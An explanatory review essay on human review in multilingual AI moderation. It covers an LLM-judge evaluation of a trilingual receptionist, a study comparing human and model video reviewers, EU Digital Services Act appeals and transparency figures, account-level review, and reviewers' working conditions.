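*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model only to select cases for human review. The system tests a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. The receptionist answers visitors aloud and on screen in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and bystanders who hear its answers may take them for the institution's official position.

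Meng, who works at a technology company in Shenzhen, prepared 27 questions in all three languages, making 81 test items. The questions covered nine types of topic, mostly politically sensitive ones, in neutral, mild and emotionally charged wording. An LLM judge gave each answer a risk label and scored it from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, such as accuracy, taking a personal stance and suitability for a public space, for a maximum of 24.

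An answer becomes a candidate for review if it scores below 20, if its label is anything other than "excellent", or if the highest and lowest scores for the same question across languages differ by at least three points. People can also mark answers for review. The reviewer then looks for problems such as promises made on the institution's behalf or positions that differ between languages.

Scores differed between languages on 14 of the 27 questions, and by at least three points on five of them, even though the average score of 23.15 suggests a system with few problems.

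| Topic and wording | English | Mandarin | Cantonese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on public statements, charged | 24 | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| Conflicting accounts from different regions, charged | 24 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Ambiguous attribution, charged | 19 | 21 | 24 | 5 |
| Ambiguous attribution, mild | 24 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Interpretation of a system of government, charged | 23 | 20 | 23 | 3 |

Cantonese had the lowest score in three of these groups but the highest in another, so a separate threshold for Cantonese would not solve the problem.

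The risk label was a poor guide to which answers needed review. The judge labelled 80 of the 81 answers "excellent", including the three with the lowest scores. If people had reviewed only answers with a worse label, they would have seen one answer and missed those three. The judge also gave every answer full marks for consistency between languages, because it processed one answer at a time and could not compare them. Meng plans to have it score the three language versions together.

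The gap rule can miss questions whose answers are mediocre in all three languages. One Mandarin answer scored 19, but its question isn't among the five with large gaps, so the English and Cantonese answers can't have scored more than 21, and the gap rule alone would have missed all three. Together, the rules select 16 of the 81 answers, or about 20%. That is manageable for a test set but not for live traffic, where an operator would also lack the other two versions of each question.

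After a reviewer confirms a failure, the operator repairs the system and repeats the test. Meng recommends closing a case after at least three passes in a row. Three passes are weak evidence that an intermittent fault is fixed. If the fault still appears in 30% of runs, the system has a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of passing all three.

The study reports no results from human review, so it can't show that people correct the judge's mistakes. All the scores come from the judge, and some of the smaller gaps may be random because the runs weren't repeated. Meng calls the score gap a weak proxy for a real difference in policy and plans to compare the judge with people on 30 to 50 answers.

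### People and models on the same videos

Levi and colleagues compared professional reviewers with six models. Both checked 1,500 social media videos for content that some advertisers want to avoid: drugs, alcohol or tobacco; death or military conflict; and children's content. The researchers work for Zefr, a vendor with a commercial interest in the result.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
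|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 98% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 91% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 91% | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 85% | 88% | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 87% | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 86% | $459 |

In one test comparing people with Gemini 2.0 Flash, human review mainly reduced false alarms. Gemini found as many of the risky videos as people did, but it wrongly flagged about 150 of the 677 safe ones, compared with about 16 for people. Human review cost about 65 cents per video, and Gemini about 4 cents.

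The researchers suggest using a model as the first filter and people as the second. On this collection, people would check about 960 flagged videos, and the total cost would fall from $974 to about $680. The saving is small because more than half of the videos were risky. If only 1% were risky and the error rates stayed the same, Gemini would flag about 23% of the videos, and the cost would fall to about $285.

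The comparison favours people, because they also produced the labels. The 98% comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample of their decisions. Where a mistaken label went unchecked, a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong. In one case, all six models recognised that a video about a fictional serial killer concerned death. The human reviewer missed this, and the senior colleague corrected the label. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

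The models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. All of them classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because of the word "addiction". Levi and colleagues don't give scores by language, so we don't know how much worse the models did.

They also don't report how often two reviewers, working separately, gave the same answer. That figure matters because no machine can be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to test it. Raw agreement can mislead when harm is rare. If two people each flag 10% of messages completely at random, they still agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

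kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 90% of messages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Few of the studies covered so far measured anything like this. In the BabelGuard project, people agreed with language models' labels for 72.6% of chatbot responses, and in Mozilla's Farsi test one person supplied all the human scores.

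### What appeals reveal

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise how these complaints are decided, and a platform may not decide them by automated means alone. This rule doesn't cover the original decision, so it allows TikTok's automatic removals.

Successful appeals also help measure how often the automated system removes posts wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues point out that each one is a removal the platform admits was wrong, so the number of successful appeals is a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were then wrong, so the platform missed its target. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or depend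 on new evidence, but these would have to make up more than 36% of all reversals to change the conclusion.

This works even though the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because wrongful removals that nobody contests can only add to the true total. For the same reason, a low number of reversals doesn't show that wrongful removals are rare. Users may not know how to appeal, or the form may not be in their language. A platform can also reduce the number of reversals by rejecting valid appeals.

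User reports provide a similar limit on recall. If the platform correctly removed at most a million posts, and reports led it to remove another 140,000 that it had wrongly left up, then

recall ≤ 1,000,000 / 1,140,000 ≈ 88%.

The calculation is valid only if the million covers every correct removal in that category, including those by other systems. It doesn't replace a random sample of passed traffic, which can also reveal harm that no user reported.

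Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body, such as the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases whose content it could examine. The centre found 52% of the contested removals unjustified, and it thought the content should have come down in 63% of the cases where the platform had left it up.

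These rates cover only decisions that someone contested, so the error rate for all decisions could be far lower. They also leave out more than 7,000 cases in which the platform didn't supply the content and the user won automatically. The centre's decisions aren't binding. Complaining to the company itself can also be hard. The law firm Slaughter and May notes a preliminary finding by the European Commission that Meta's procedure for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Act.

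### What platforms report about languages

The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report, for each official EU language, how many moderators they have and how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025, a common template has specified accuracy, precision and recall as the measures of automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025.

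| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
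| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues list LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language, but later say it reported by country. A breakdown by country is a poor substitute for one by language because Belgium, for example, has three official languages, and a figure for Ireland would mostly describe posts in English, not Irish.

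The accuracy figures aren't comparable, because they depend on how much of the tested content was harmful. If π is that share, r the recall and P the precision, then

accuracy = 1 − π × [(1 − r) + r(1 − P)/P].

Facebook's near-perfect accuracy and 52% recall are compatible only if at most about 1% of the content it counted broke the rules. TikTok's three figures imply that about 96% of its counted content did. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that it missed nearly all the content that broke its rules, so the figure probably reflects a different way of counting.

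Agarwal and colleagues explain how such differences can arise. The law doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could calculate it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. Rejecting more appeals would then improve the score. The platform has to disclose its method but doesn't have to set a target in advance.

Staff numbers are also hard to compare. Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English and that only 4% worked exclusively in it. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. A moderator who works in three languages may also appear three times, so adding up the figures for each language can overstate the number of staff.

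TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in August 2026, according to Social Media Today, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that even the larger staff included nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Outsiders can't tell from the decline whether TikTok's decisions got worse in any language. They would need accuracy figures for each language.

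Platforms also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, but these records don't reliably show when a person was involved either. X marked nearly all its entries as non-automated, although it recorded most decisions on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no individual decision as fully automated. Snapchat does say that people review every notice from a "trusted flagger", an organisation that national authorities recognise as expert in illegal content.

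*Trading nuance for scale*, a study of moderation under the Act, points out that platforms don't have to record the language of the content they moderate. The duty to report accuracy also covers only official EU languages. A platform could meet all its reporting duties without revealing how well it moderates Arabic or Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak.

### Reviewing accounts instead of messages

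An AI company can also have staff review accounts. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes reviews, sometimes by staff, of accounts that repeatedly reach a risk threshold. These reviews don't delay ordinary replies, and the reviewer can look for patterns that no single message reveals.

Requiring several flags also removes many false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages at random, someone who sends 100 of them gets one flag on average and has about a 1 in 290 chance of getting five or more. But real errors aren't random. A toxicologist's questions may trigger the classifier every day, so a rule based on repeated flags tends to select people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. To recognise this, the reviewer needs enough expertise and must understand the user's language.

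Account reviews intrude more on privacy because staff may read weeks of conversation, most of which was never flagged. At the pharmacy, this could include a family's medical history. Showing only the flagged exchanges would protect the family better, but it could leave out the earlier message in which the parent explained that the child had a fever. One compromise is to start with the flagged exchange, hide names, and require reviewers to record a reason before opening the rest. Some operators' contracts forbid human review, so their guardrails have to work without this stage.

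### The reviewer's working conditions

Levi and colleagues note that disturbing content has documented effects on reviewers' well-being. A cascade shortens the review queue but raises the proportion of harmful messages in it. In the first section's example, a classifier flags 10,940 messages, 950 of them harmful. If a judge then removes most of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 955 messages, 855 of them harmful. At five minutes each, the work falls from about 912 hours to 80, but the reviewers still read nearly as much harmful material. If an operator cut its staff in proportion to the hours, each remaining reviewer would see about ten times as much of it as before.

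Reviewers may also defer to automated verdicts. Meng warns that people easily treat automatic scores as conclusions. Suppose a language-model judge is wrong about 100 of 500 escalated cases, and a careful reviewer would correct 90 of those errors. If the reviewer accepts half of the judge's verdicts without checking them, the number of corrections falls to about 45. The risk is greatest when the reviewer can't read the language of the original message.

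Adding another reviewer doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the judge by hiding its verdict in a random share of cases and comparing those decisions with the rest. It can also add cases with a deliberately wrong verdict and count how many the reviewers correct. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar blind check for successful appeals, in which a second reviewer judges the removal without knowing the outcome. Each language needs its own check. At 25 Yoruba cases a day, the pharmacy would get about 150 blind decisions a month by hiding the verdict in a fifth of them.
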